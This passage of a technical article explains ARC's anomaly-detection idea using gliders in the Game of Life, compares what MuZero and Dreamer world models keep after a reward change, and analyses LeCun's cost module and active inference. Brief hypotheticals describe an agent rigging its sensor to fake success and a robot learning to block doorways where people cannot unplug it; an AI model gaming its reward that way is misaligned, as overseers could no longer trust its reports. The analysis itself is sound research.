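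They then train a model to predict the sensor readings. Suppose it learns to fill a large grid at random, with 10 per cent of cells alive, run the game's rules for 1,000 steps and print what the two sensors would show. The model contains cells and rules but no variable for gliders. The task is to find the gliders in the model automatically, with a method that could still work on a model too large for anyone to understand.

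ARC proposes to look for the reason the model predicts the correlation. A crude calculation that treats all cells as independent predicts no correlation. A better one includes gliders. A glider starts at any given cell of the random grid with a probability of about 0.004 per cent. The cells ahead of it are probably empty, and it passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. This predicts the pattern on about 0.004 per cent of steps, which is below the true rate of 0.01 per cent but 40 times the rate expected from coincidence.

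The explanation refers to specific events in the model (five cells in the right arrangement and a clear path), so the scientists can also use it as a detector. When the pattern appears in a new run, a program can check whether those events happened. If they did not, something else made the sensors fire.

The glider is not a natural latent over single readings of the two sensors. Only about one in ten firings of A precedes a firing of B, so a single firing of A leaves the scientists 90 per cent sure that no glider will arrive. ARC's method does not need redundancy because it uses how the model produces the readings, while Wentworth and Lorell's conditions involve only probabilities.

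The correlation may also have other causes. Gliders might account for 99.99 per cent of it, and another small pattern, called an acorn, for the rest. ARC would have the program search for any explanation that covers at least 99.9 per cent of the correlation in the training data but does not cover the case in question. If an acorn caused that case, an explanation that leaves out acorns meets both conditions, so the program flags the case as possibly not a glider.

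The same strictness causes trouble with gliders that have an unusual origin. Some patterns, called glider guns, send out one glider after another. Anyone would call these gliders, but the program would flag them because the original explanation was about gliders that form by chance in the starting grid. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two firings. A glider passing A is a later cause than whatever produced the glider, so its origin would no longer matter. ARC is not sure whether this will work.

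The program might also flag everything. Any new run has some feature that was rare in the training data, and one can always reduce the explanation to cover only runs without that feature. The reduced explanation still covers nearly all the training data, but not the new run. ARC hopes to rule out such reductions by restricting the form of explanations, but it has not shown how.

ARC also applies the idea to strawberries, whose shape, colour, seeds and flavour regularly occur together. A strawberry is then whatever usually causes this combination. A laboratory fake would not count, and neither would an atom-for-atom copy, since a copying machine, rather than the usual cause, made its properties occur together. ARC first considered this a flaw but later decided it was correct. For example, if you ask a machine to take you across town, you don't want it to kill you and build an identical person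 at the other end.

The same rule gives the wrong answer for a diamond. A diamond maximizer that learned about diamonds from mined stones would not count the ones it made itself, although making them is its whole task. Most people care about a person's history but not about a carbon lattice's, and the machine can't tell from correlations in its training data whether its designer cares about an object's history.

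## World models learned with and without the reward: MuZero and Dreamer

An object such as a glider can be found in a learned model only if the model keeps track of it, and what the model keeps track of depends on the error that its training reduces. Two families of game-playing agents are trained to reduce very different errors. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns to predict rewards and quantities that depend on them. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since the same year, learns mainly to reconstruct what it observes, and a separate component predicts the reward. Both methods produce strong players, and they differ less in playing strength than in what could be reused if somebody later wanted the agent to pursue another goal.

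### MuZero's three functions

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, played Go, chess and shogi by searching through future positions with the rules of the game built in. MuZero has to learn its own substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)
r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)
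p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

The representation function *h* turns the observations so far, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a hidden state s⁰, which is a long list of numbers. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and returns its estimated value *v* and a policy *p*, which gives each action a probability. By applying *g* repeatedly, MuZero can follow an imagined sequence of moves without producing a picture of the board.

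To train the functions, the program takes a stretch of a past game, runs *g* forward along the actions the agent really took, and compares the predictions with what happened. The error it reduces is

Σ_k [ l^r(u_(t+k), r^k) + l^v(z_(t+k), v^k) + l^p(π_(t+k), p^k) ] + c‖θ‖²,

where *k* runs from 0 to 5. The first term compares the predicted reward with the reward *u* that the agent received. The second compares the predicted value with *z*, which in board games is the final result (1, 0 or −1) and in Atari games is the sum of the next few rewards plus an estimate of what follows them. The third compares the policy with π, the proportions in which a search ahead tried the different actions. The last term only discourages large connection strengths.

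None of these terms trains the model to predict observations, so the hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen. It also doesn't have to correspond to the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

MuZero plans with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It starts from the hidden state for the current position and runs a series of simulations, each of which follows a path of imagined actions until it reaches a state that no earlier simulation visited. There it stops and uses the value from *f* as its estimate of everything that would come later. The program averages these estimates back along the path, and the agent then tends to choose the action that the simulations tried most often. At each state along the way, a simulation takes the action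 with the highest

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N_a),

where Q(a) is the average result of action *a* so far, N_a is the number of times the simulations have tried it, N is the total for all actions, and *c* is about 1.25.

Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. After six simulations of the first and two of the second, their average results are 0.5 and 0.6. The scores are then about 0.95 and 0.72, so the next simulation tries the first move again, although the second has the higher average. If the averages were the same after 90 and 10 simulations, the scores would be about 0.62 and 0.71, and the next simulation would try the second move. With enough simulations, the average results can therefore outweigh the policy's probabilities.

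MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. It also beat the previous best Atari agent, which had no world model, in 42 of 57 games. In Go, searching with MuZero's learned model worked as well as searching with AlphaZero's perfect one, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Extra search helped less in Atari games, and stopped helping after about 100 simulations.

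### What MuZero is free to forget

Training shapes a feature only through the outputs that depend on it. In MuZero, corrections to the network's connections all start from the reward, the value or the policy and pass back through the layers to the input. To predict the score in a game with a bouncing ball, the network needs to locate the ball, so it needs features for edges and small shapes. Nothing in this training requires it to carry the scenery behind the ball through to the hidden state. The early layers may well respond to the scenery too, since features that detect the ball's edges can also detect other edges, but a later layer can't use anything that earlier layers have dropped.

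Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model of this kind has to get right. Many planning methods repeat a step called a Bellman update. Take a policy π and any function *v* that gives each state a number. The update replaces the number for state *s* with

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)],

which is the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted number for the state that follows. The policy supplies the action *a*, and the model supplies the reward and the next state *s′*. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and every function in those sets. An agent that plans with nothing else has no reason to prefer one of the models to the other.

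Suppose the delivery robot is standing at the right door with a parcel, and the porch lamp may be on or off. The robot can set the parcel down, which ends its round and earns a reward of 1, or press the lamp switch, which earns nothing. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The best plan is to deliver at once, so the state has a value of 1 whether the lamp is on or off, and pressing the switch first is worth 0.9 in both cases.

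A simpler model could merge the two states into one called "at the door with a parcel", in which pressing the switch changes nothing. Under any policy, this model gives the same Bellman updates as the true one for every function that assigns the two original states the same number. The equivalence fails if we add a function that gives 0 to "lamp on" and 1 to "lamp off". Starting with the lamp on, the true update for pressing the switch is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The merged model can't represent this function because it has only one state for both lamp settings.

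Now suppose the homeowner wants a dark porch, and the robot earns 1 for delivering with the lamp off and 0 for delivering with it on. An agent with the true model only has to learn two new rewards. If the lamp is on, it presses the switch and then delivers, for a value of 0.9, and if the lamp is off, it delivers at once, for a value of 1. The merged model can predict only one reward for delivery. If the lamp was on for half of the deliveries it learned from, its best prediction is 0.5. Pressing the switch before delivering then seems to be worth only 0.45, so the robot always delivers immediately and gets nothing on half of its rounds.

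More data about the new reward won't help while the features stay the same, because they don't show whether the lamp is on, and no single reward prediction is right for both cases. The agent has to learn to detect the lamp's state, and then learn what the switch does. The merged model can still handle some other reward changes, such as a reward of 5 for each delivery or a small penalty for each press, because it contains everything they depend on.

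Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model is left. With a third state for the end of the round, the porch has three states and two actions, so its table of transition probabilities has 18 entries. If the policies cover both actions, each independent function gives six equations, one for each pair of state and action, so three independent functions determine the whole table.

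Leaving things out of a model can be an advantage. In small tasks such as catching a falling object, Grimm and colleagues gave models too little capacity to describe everything. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, especially when capacity was most limited. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also lists the ability to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage of such models. But what is unrelated can change with the task, as the porch lamp did when the owner gave the robot a different one.

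MuZero predicts a policy and a distribution over values, so it has to get more right than a model that predicts a single value. Grimm and colleagues suggest that this may explain its success. But all these quantities derive from one reward. MuZero's hidden state might still register the lamp by accident, because the training objective neither rewards nor penalizes keeping it, and a large network may have spare capacity.

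### Plans the agent would not have tried

A changed reward also calls for different behaviour, so it matters how well the model predicts the results of actions the agent rarely takes. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this without changing the reward. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. Then they compared the rewards each agent's model predicted with the rewards the real game gave for the same actions.

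The predictions for the agent's own way of playing were very accurate over a step or two and became steadily worse over longer stretches. He et al. then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task, and of four actions in the other two, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The error was larger for less likely sequences in all three games and throughout training.

They also saved each agent at different stages and used its early models to evaluate its later behaviour. The errors were large in the pole and landing tasks. An early model may therefore be too inaccurate to identify a better way of playing, even if the search finds it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the test covered five steps instead of ten.

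The last experiment measured how much the model helps with planning. He and his colleagues replaced the learned value estimates in the search with random play inside the model, so that a good value estimate could not make up for a bad model. They also removed the policy's influence, so that the search began with all actions weighted equally. With this free search, the pole agents had some success, but did much worse than agents that had the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, the free search failed completely. When they restored the policy's influence, planning did better than the policy alone in the pole task and Lunar Lander, but by less than with the true rules. In Breakout, it did no better than the policy alone.

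MuZero's policy thus also seems to keep the search among actions whose results the model can predict well. In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that the model's errors were smaller along the paths that the policy favoured. They suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and rather little as a simulator. This explanation fits Schrittwieser and colleagues' results in Atari better than their results in Go, which He and colleagues did not test.

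The finding suggests that it would be hard to give MuZero a new goal just by rescoring the futures it imagines. Its search also relies on a value estimate and a policy, both learned from the old reward. If someone replaced only the reward predictions, the search would still favour actions learned for the old reward, and the model would be least reliable when the search tried other actions.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes versions of MuZero for games of chance, very large sets of actions and learning from stored data. Another version, EfficientZero, adds an error term that compares the hidden state predicted by *g* with the one *h* computes when the next observation arrives. This gives the model a training signal on steps without any reward. It still doesn't force the model to represent the porch lamp, because a hidden state that contains no information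 about the lamp can be perfectly predictable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the original MuZero as an abstract, value-equivalent model with search inside it, and calls it one of the most important bridges between planning and the learning of values.

### Dreamer's reconstructions

DreamerV3, the third generation of Dreamer, also plans in terms of a compact latent state, but its latent state has to contain enough information to redraw the observation. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, described the agent, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2025. Its world model has these main parts:

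| Part | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Sequence model | h_t = f(h_(t−1), z_(t−1), a_(t−1)) |
| Encoder | z_t, from h_t and the observation x_t |
| Dynamics predictor | a guess at z_t, from h_t alone |
| Decoder | a reconstruction of x_t, from h_t and z_t |
| Reward predictor | the reward r_t, from h_t and z_t |

The recurrent state *h* is a running summary of the past. The latent code *z* describes the present as a set of discrete choices, each from a fixed list of options. At each step, the dynamics predictor estimates the code before the observation arrives, and the encoder then determines it using the observation. Bayesian filtering alternates between prediction and correction in the same way. Another part of the model predicts whether the game will continue.

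Training reduces the sum of three errors. The first covers the reconstruction, the reward and whether the game continues. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's code and the dynamics predictor's output, and it trains the predictor to match the code. The third is the same divergence with a weight of 0.1, and it trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. This conflicts with reconstruction, because the easiest code to predict is one that never changes. To keep the encoder from producing such a code, training ignores both divergences once they are small enough.

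*MuDreamer* (2024) explains that the decoder requires all the information about the observation to pass through the latent state. If the porch lamp is in view, a latent state that omits it will produce a wrong picture, even if the robot's reward doesn't depend on lamps. But the model can still neglect small objects, because the error depends on how much of the picture changes. A small indicator light may cover four pixels and a brick wall four thousand, so a model with limited capacity will tend to reconstruct the wall more accurately. Schrittwieser and colleagues object that models of this kind use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant.

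Dreamer then learns to act by practicing in its world model's predictions. Starting from a remembered situation, the world model and a policy network called the actor generate an imagined sequence of about 15 steps, and the reward predictor predicts the reward at each step. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the value of each imagined state, including rewards beyond the end of the sequence. The actor learns to take actions that lead to higher total reward. In the real game, the actor chooses actions without search.

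Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals build useful features. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the reconstruction error or the errors in reward and value from shaping the latent state. DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on the reconstruction error. One likely reason is that reconstruction provides far more information. LeCun (2022) estimates in lecture slides that a reward provides a few bits for some of the examples a machine sees, while predicting parts of the input provides millions of bits for each example.

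### Diamonds, with and without practice

Hafner and colleagues' best-known test of DreamerV3 was getting a diamond in the video game Minecraft. A player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to gather wood, make tools, mine iron and dig deep underground, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 learned without human examples and received a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones, from the first log to the diamond.

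The milestones matter because DreamerV3 discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. The game runs at 20 steps per second, so a reward 50 seconds away counts for about 5 per cent of its full value, and a diamond 20 minutes away would count for almost nothing. The agent does not need to value the diamond from the start, because reaching each milestone brings the next one near enough for its reward to count.

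All ten DreamerV3 agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while none of the comparison agents did. By the end of training, though, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of its episodes. Researchers still use DreamerV3 as a baseline. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), for example, compares the smallest version of DreamerV3 with agents that build their models with the help of a language model.

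The game adds 1 to DreamerV3's reward when a diamond enters the inventory, and the reward predictor learns which latent states go with that signal. Nobody had to locate diamonds in the world model, whereas the designer of the diamond maximizer would have to. Hibbard wanted a matching algorithm to find this kind of connection, but DreamerV3 learns it from the reward, so a faulty reward would produce a faulty connection.

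DreamerV3's world model also depends indirectly on the reward, because the agent learns from its own experience and the reward influences where it goes. If deserts never lead to a milestone, the agent will rarely visit them, and its model of deserts will be poor however much detail the decoder reproduces.

Dreamer 4 removes this dependence by learning from a fixed collection of recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of Minecraft video with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They first trained a network to compress and reconstruct the video, then a larger one to predict the compressed video from its past and the player's actions. Neither step used a reward. Next they added parts that predict the action and the reward for each of 20 tasks, while continuing to train the video predictions. Finally they froze the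 main network and trained only a policy and a value estimate, entirely on imagined games.

The resulting agent got a diamond in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long episodes, without having played the game before. It made an iron pickaxe, the last tool it needs for a diamond, in 29 per cent. An agent that Hafner and colleagues built on Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, made one in 11 per cent by imitating the same players. The rise from DreamerV3's 0.4 per cent to 0.7 per cent for diamonds doesn't measure progress, because DreamerV3 practised in the game itself, without human recordings and with simpler controls.

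The network receives the current task as an extra input, but the parts that predict the video cannot use it, which keeps the agent's goals from distorting its predictions. Only the parts that choose actions and predict rewards can use it. In the recordings, players who set out to find a diamond often find one. If the video prediction could depend on the task, the network might learn to predict a diamond because the task is to find one, even when the player digs in the wrong place. Training a policy in such a model would be useless because every plan would appear to work.

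The choice of training data could also make the model's predictions too optimistic. Hafner and colleagues drew half of the recordings at random and the other half from stretches in which the player completed one of the tasks. They used only the random half to train the video predictions, because a model trained mostly on successes would have predicted too many of them.

### What a new reward leaves standing

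*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) separates the goal from the world model much as the expected utility formula does. The next state depends on the environment, and the reward depends on the task. Both are defined on the true state, which includes the porch lamp and everything else a task might depend on, but a learned agent's reward predictor can use only the features that the network has kept.

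The three agents would therefore keep different parts after a change of reward:

| | MuZero | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Features and dynamics** | keep only if the new reward depends on nothing the model dropped | mostly keep | keep |
| **Reward predictor** | retrain | retrain | retrain for the new task |
| **Value and policy** | retrain | retrain in imagination | retrain in imagination |

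The table follows from how the agents work. A new reward could still depend on something that even a Dreamer model represents badly. However, Dreamer 4 provides some direct evidence, since one world model serves all 20 of its tasks. To get a diamond, the agent follows a list of these tasks, so its goal changes several times within one game while its model of Minecraft stays the same.

Training an agent for a new goal also requires examples of that goal being met. Someone who wanted DreamerV3 to collect flowers could go through its stored experience, mark the moments when it picked one, and retrain the reward predictor on those. The critic and actor could then learn from imagined games without more real play. MuZero's stored games would be useful too, because the saved images still show the flowers even if the hidden state doesn't represent them. But MuZero would have to learn to represent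 flowers from these images before it could plan with them.

None of this helps if the recordings don't cover what the new goal requires. Minecraft has two further worlds, the Nether and the End, which look different from the ordinary one. When Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's model without any video of the Nether, it predicted the Nether badly. They then included video of both worlds but supplied the players' actions only for the ordinary one. On two measures of how closely the predicted images matched the real ones, the model gained 76 and 80 per cent of the improvement that a full record of actions would have brought. It had evidently learned what the controls do in the ordinary world and applied this where it had video but no actions.

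Accuracy over longer periods is harder to achieve. Dreamer 4's model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, so it could not handle a goal that depends on what the player left in a chest ten minutes ago, whatever the reward. Items in the inventory also sometimes change for no reason. Still, when a person tried 16 tasks inside the model's imagined game, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, 14 succeeded, compared with 5 for the best rival model.

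### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture that separates the goal from the world model even more strictly. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes its six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, and an actor proposes actions. A cost module measures the agent's discomfort, a short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

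The cost module has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a critic. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) explains that the intrinsic cost is hard-wired and represents basic needs such as avoiding pain and hunger. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. To choose an action, the agent imagines the consequences of possible actions and looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost. All the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost and use this to improve the plan before acting.

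LeCun also wants the world model to learn its features by prediction, but without generating images. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, one network turns each observation into a list of features, and another predicts the features of the next observation from those of the present one. The model doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree, so it can drop details that are impossible to foresee. Giving every observation the same features would reduce the prediction error to zero but make the features useless, so the training objective needs another term to prevent this.

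A milder version of the same fault is to favour things that hardly change. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) cites a paper by Vlad Sobal, LeCun and others whose title states that these architectures "focus on slow features". A static background is easier to predict than a ball that crosses it, but the ball usually matters more. Of the three kinds of training, MuZero's favours what affects the reward, Dreamer's what takes up space in the picture, and LeCun's what is predictable. Any of them may leave out something that a later goal refers to.

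Researchers have built working versions of the perception and prediction modules. One example is DINO-WM, which Gaoyue Zhou, LeCun and two colleagues presented in 2025 and which *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) cites. It predicts features that an image network had already learned from other data. The user sets a goal by supplying a picture of the desired outcome, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted features are closest to the picture's. The user can easily change the goal without retraining the agent, but the picture also specifies things the user may not care about, such as the lighting. In March 2026, Lucas Maes, LeCun and colleagues followed DINO-WM with *LeWorldModel*, which learns its features and predictions together, directly from pixels.

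Better prediction doesn't determine what the intrinsic cost should be. The designer has to set that cost before training, so she can connect it to an input such as a battery gauge, but not to a feature that represents a person in distress, because the model hasn't learned that feature yet.

The critic can use the learned features, and *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* suggests that changes in the critic could reflect the influence of culture, norms and other people. But a critic that learns to predict the intrinsic cost will reflect a norm only if breaking the norm tends to raise that cost. Suppose a robot's intrinsic cost depends only on how low its battery is. The robot will learn not to block a doorway if the people it blocks tend to unplug its charger, but it will keep blocking doorways where they can't reach the plug.

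## Preferences placed inside the world model: active inference and telic states

LeCun's intrinsic cost and Dreamer's reward predictor are separate from the parts of the agent that predict the world. Some neuroscientists and cognitive scientists think preferences and the world model should not be separated this way. In active inference, a theory based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, an agent's preferences are predictions about what it will observe. In the newer theory of telic states, the agent's goal determines which states its model distinguishes.

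### Preferences written as expectations

An active inference agent has a distribution p(o) that gives a high probability to the observations it prefers. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) describes these preferences as the agent's prior expectations about the states it will occupy. For example, a person who prefers to be warm expects to be warm, and when she feels cold she puts on a coat to make the expectation come true.

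The agent also has an ordinary world model, which predicts what it will observe if it follows a given policy. In this theory, a policy is a sequence of actions. The agent scores each policy π by its expected free energy, and lower is better. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) gives the formula, in slightly different notation, as

G(π) = KL[q(o|π) ‖ p(o)] + E_q(s|π) H[p(o|s)].

The first term, risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state *s*, averaged over the states it expects. H is entropy, measured here with natural logarithms. A thermometer that always shows the true temperature has an ambiguity of 0, and one that shows either of two readings with equal probability has an ambiguity of ln 2, or about 0.69.

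### Why a certain success can score worse

Suppose there are two outcomes, good and bad, and the agent can always see which has happened, so there is no ambiguity. Its preferred distribution gives the good outcome 0.9 and the bad one 0.1. One policy produces the good outcome for certain, and another produces it 90 per cent of the time. Their risks are

certain policy: 1 · ln(1/0.9) = 0.105
90 per cent policy: 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.9) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.

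The agent picks the second policy, although the first would have avoided the bad outcome altogether.

An agent that maximizes the expected value of ln p(o) instead prefers the certain policy. It assigns a utility of ln 0.9 = −0.105 to the good outcome and ln 0.1 = −2.303 to the bad one, so the certain policy is worth −0.105 and the other is worth −0.325.

The risk-minimizer ranks the 90 per cent policy above certain success, and certain success above certain failure. No utility function over the two outcomes can produce this ranking, because the policy's expected utility is a weighted average of the two outcomes' utilities and cannot exceed the larger one. The risk-minimizer violates the Independence axiom, as people do in Allais's example.

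Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, trace the difference to one term:

risk = −E[ln p(o)] − H[q(o|π)].

Minimizing risk therefore means maximizing expected log preference plus the entropy of the predicted observations. In the example, the 90 per cent policy loses 0.220 in expected log preference and gains 0.325 in entropy. Millidge and colleagues also ran a numerical test using a preferred distribution with two peaks. Maximizing expected log preference produced a narrow spike at the higher peak, while minimizing the divergence reproduced both peaks.

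Millidge and colleagues suggest that minimizing divergence could explain probability matching, which psychologists often observe. When one option pays off 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, many people choose the worse option about a tenth of the time. They win on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of trials, instead of the 90 per cent they would win by always choosing the better option. The researchers accept that minimizing divergence earns less on simple tasks that never change, but think the extra exploration may make up for it on other tasks.

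### Where the exploration comes from

The entropy of an observation has two parts. One is ambiguity, and the other is the expected information gain, which measures how much the observation will on average change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Adding ambiguity to risk cancels the first part and leaves

G(π) = −E[ln p(o)] − expected information gain.

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) calls the expected log preference extrinsic value and the information gain epistemic value. The second form of the equation shows that the result in the earlier example depends on why the outcome is uncertain. With no ambiguity, the whole 0.325 is information gain. If the agent already knows the hidden state and the bad observations are pure noise, the 90 per cent policy still has a risk of 0, but its ambiguity is 0.325. The agent then prefers certain success, which has a lower expected free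 energy of 0.105.

An expected-utility maximizer such as Anna looks at the sky only because what she sees may change her decision about the umbrella. In that example, looking has an expected information gain of about 0.16, and an active inference agent would value this information even if it were staying indoors all day. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), minimizing ambiguity draws an agent towards food locations because it can best resolve its uncertainty about the environment there.

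Curiosity does not fully protect an agent from the delusion box if its preferences are about observations. Suppose the agent can rig its sensor to show the good outcome every time. The reading is then perfectly predictable, so the ambiguity is 0 and the score is 0.105. If honest work succeeds half the time and the agent can see the result, honest work scores 0.51, which is worse, so the agent rigs the sensor. If honest work succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it scores 0 and the agent leaves the sensor alone.

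Preferences can also be about hidden states, which is closer to Hibbard's remedy. Risk is then the divergence between the states the agent predicts and those it prefers. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* shows that this version of the score is never lower than the version for observations, provided the preferences and the model link states to observations in the same way. But a designer who uses the hidden-state version has to know which hidden states her preferences refer to.

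### The defenders' replies

One reply is that active inference extends expected utility theory rather than competing with it. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* describes active inference as expected utility plus an exploration bonus. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) says that removing the intrinsic value of information leaves expected utility. The algebra supports this, but in the example the bonus makes the agent accept avoidable failures.

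*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which the two approaches agree. The paper turns a reward R into preferences by making the preferred probability of each state proportional to exp(βR), where β sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. The odds of 9 to 1 in the example correspond to one value of β, and doubling that value gives odds of 81 to 1. The risk of certain success then falls to 0.012 and the risk of the 90 per cent policy rises to 0.127, so the agent switches to certain success.

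Even if the agent could choose any odds, it would aim for 81 to 1. The preferred distribution puts all its weight on the best states only as β grows without limit. In that limit, minimizing risk also maximizes expected reward, and among policies with equal expected reward, the agent takes the one with the highest entropy of future states.

Da Costa and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the rewards and the probabilities with which its actions change the world. Even then, standard active inference is guaranteed to maximize reward only when it plans one step ahead, because it scores sequences of actions without allowing for what the agent will see along the way.

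Suppose a robot that turns left enters one of two rooms, with equal odds, and each room has a different correct door. Once inside, it can see which room it is in and choose the correct door every time. But a robot that compares fixed plans gives "left, then the first door" only a 50 per cent chance of success, so it turns right if that offers 60 per cent. A newer version of active inference, called sophisticated inference, plans backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well in whatever situation it reaches. Da Costa and colleagues prove that sophisticated inference maximizes reward over any finite number of steps, again as β grows without limit.

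These results show that a designer can make an active inference agent maximize reward, but she has to know how the agent will use the preference values she sets. If she writes 0.9 to mean "strongly preferred", the agent will treat it as a target frequency.

The other reply is that people do behave this way. Schwartenbeck and colleagues asked 20 people, who had not eaten for at least three and a half hours, to choose between lotteries over snacks. Each snack in a lottery was equally likely, so a lottery with more snacks had a higher entropy. Expected utility and entropy both helped predict the choices. On trials where active inference predicted a clear preference and expected utility theory predicted a near-random or opposite choice, 75 per cent of choices matched active inference. In a second experiment, with nothing to win, 19 people chose between sets of colours and tended to choose those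 with more colours.

The results are evidence against a model in which people care only about the average appeal of the snacks. They are weaker evidence for active inference, because entropy in these lotteries depended only on the number of different snacks, and people may simply prefer lotteries with more kinds of snack. The crucial trials also compared options of similar appeal, so they did not test whether anyone would accept a one-in-ten chance of a bad outcome when a good one was available for certain.

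### States defined by a goal

Active inference still has two distributions, one for what the agent predicts and one for what it prefers, and a designer can change the second without changing the first. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose a closer connection, in which the goal determines what counts as a state. They call such states telic, from the Greek *telos* (end or purpose).

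In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) trace the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that people group things under one concept because the things serve the same purpose. A mug and a glass are both cups to someone who wants a drink, and on his view nothing more fundamental makes them alike.

The formal theory starts with an experience, which is a finite sequence of observations and actions,

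h = o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_n, a_n.

Since the same behaviour can lead to different experiences, the theory works with probability distributions over them. Δ(H) is the set of all such distributions. A goal *g* is a preference relation on this set, and A ~_g B means that A and B are equally good for the goal. The telic states are then

S_g = Δ(H)/~_g,

where the slash means that all equally good distributions form a single state.

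In the 2025 paper's example, someone has six possible routes to a park. If she only wants to get there, all six belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, they split into two states, the routes that pass her favourite café and the routes that don't. MuZero can also merge states whose differences don't affect its reward, but that merging results from training, whereas the grouping of routes follows from the definition of a telic state.

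A telic agent learns by changing its policy so that the experiences it produces become more like those in the telic state it wants to reach. The distance is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, taken to the nearest distribution in that state. As the agent gathers more experiences, the probability that they match the desired state shrinks, and it shrinks faster when this distance is larger.

Amir and colleagues applied the theory to data from rats that sniffed an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. One well gave more liquid or gave it sooner, and the experimenters changed these conditions between blocks of trials. For each rat, the researchers fitted a goal with three weights, for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side. The first two weights were significantly larger for the rats than for simulated animals that chose at random, but the third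 was not. The method can therefore detect a preference for more sugar sooner. An ordinary reward model could also do this, and Amir and colleagues compared the rats only with random choice.

### When the goal moves

*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) examines what happens when a goal changes and the agent can adjust its behaviour only a little at a time. The simulated agent takes 30 random steps along a line, starting at 0. Its goal is to finish between 1 and 3 and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1. It can't detect differences in probability smaller than 0.1, so it has three telic states: more likely to reach the good region, more likely to reach the bad one, or about equally likely to reach either. Each new policy may differ from the previous one by at most one bit per step.

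At first the agent can reach all three telic states. The researchers then move the centre of the good region from 2 to 2.5 and report that the agent can no longer reach the good state. Their algorithm adds an intermediate telic state, which the agent ranks between its starting state and the good state. The agent changes its policy to reach the intermediate state, and from there the good state is within one bit again.

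The printed formulas do not support the claim that the good state moves out of reach. Under them, a policy with an average step of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.5 reaches the moved region with a probability of about 0.28 and the bad one with a probability of 0.08. This policy differs from the starting policy by only 0.46 bits per step. The simulation therefore illustrates how the algorithm is meant to work but does not measure how hard it is to change a goal.

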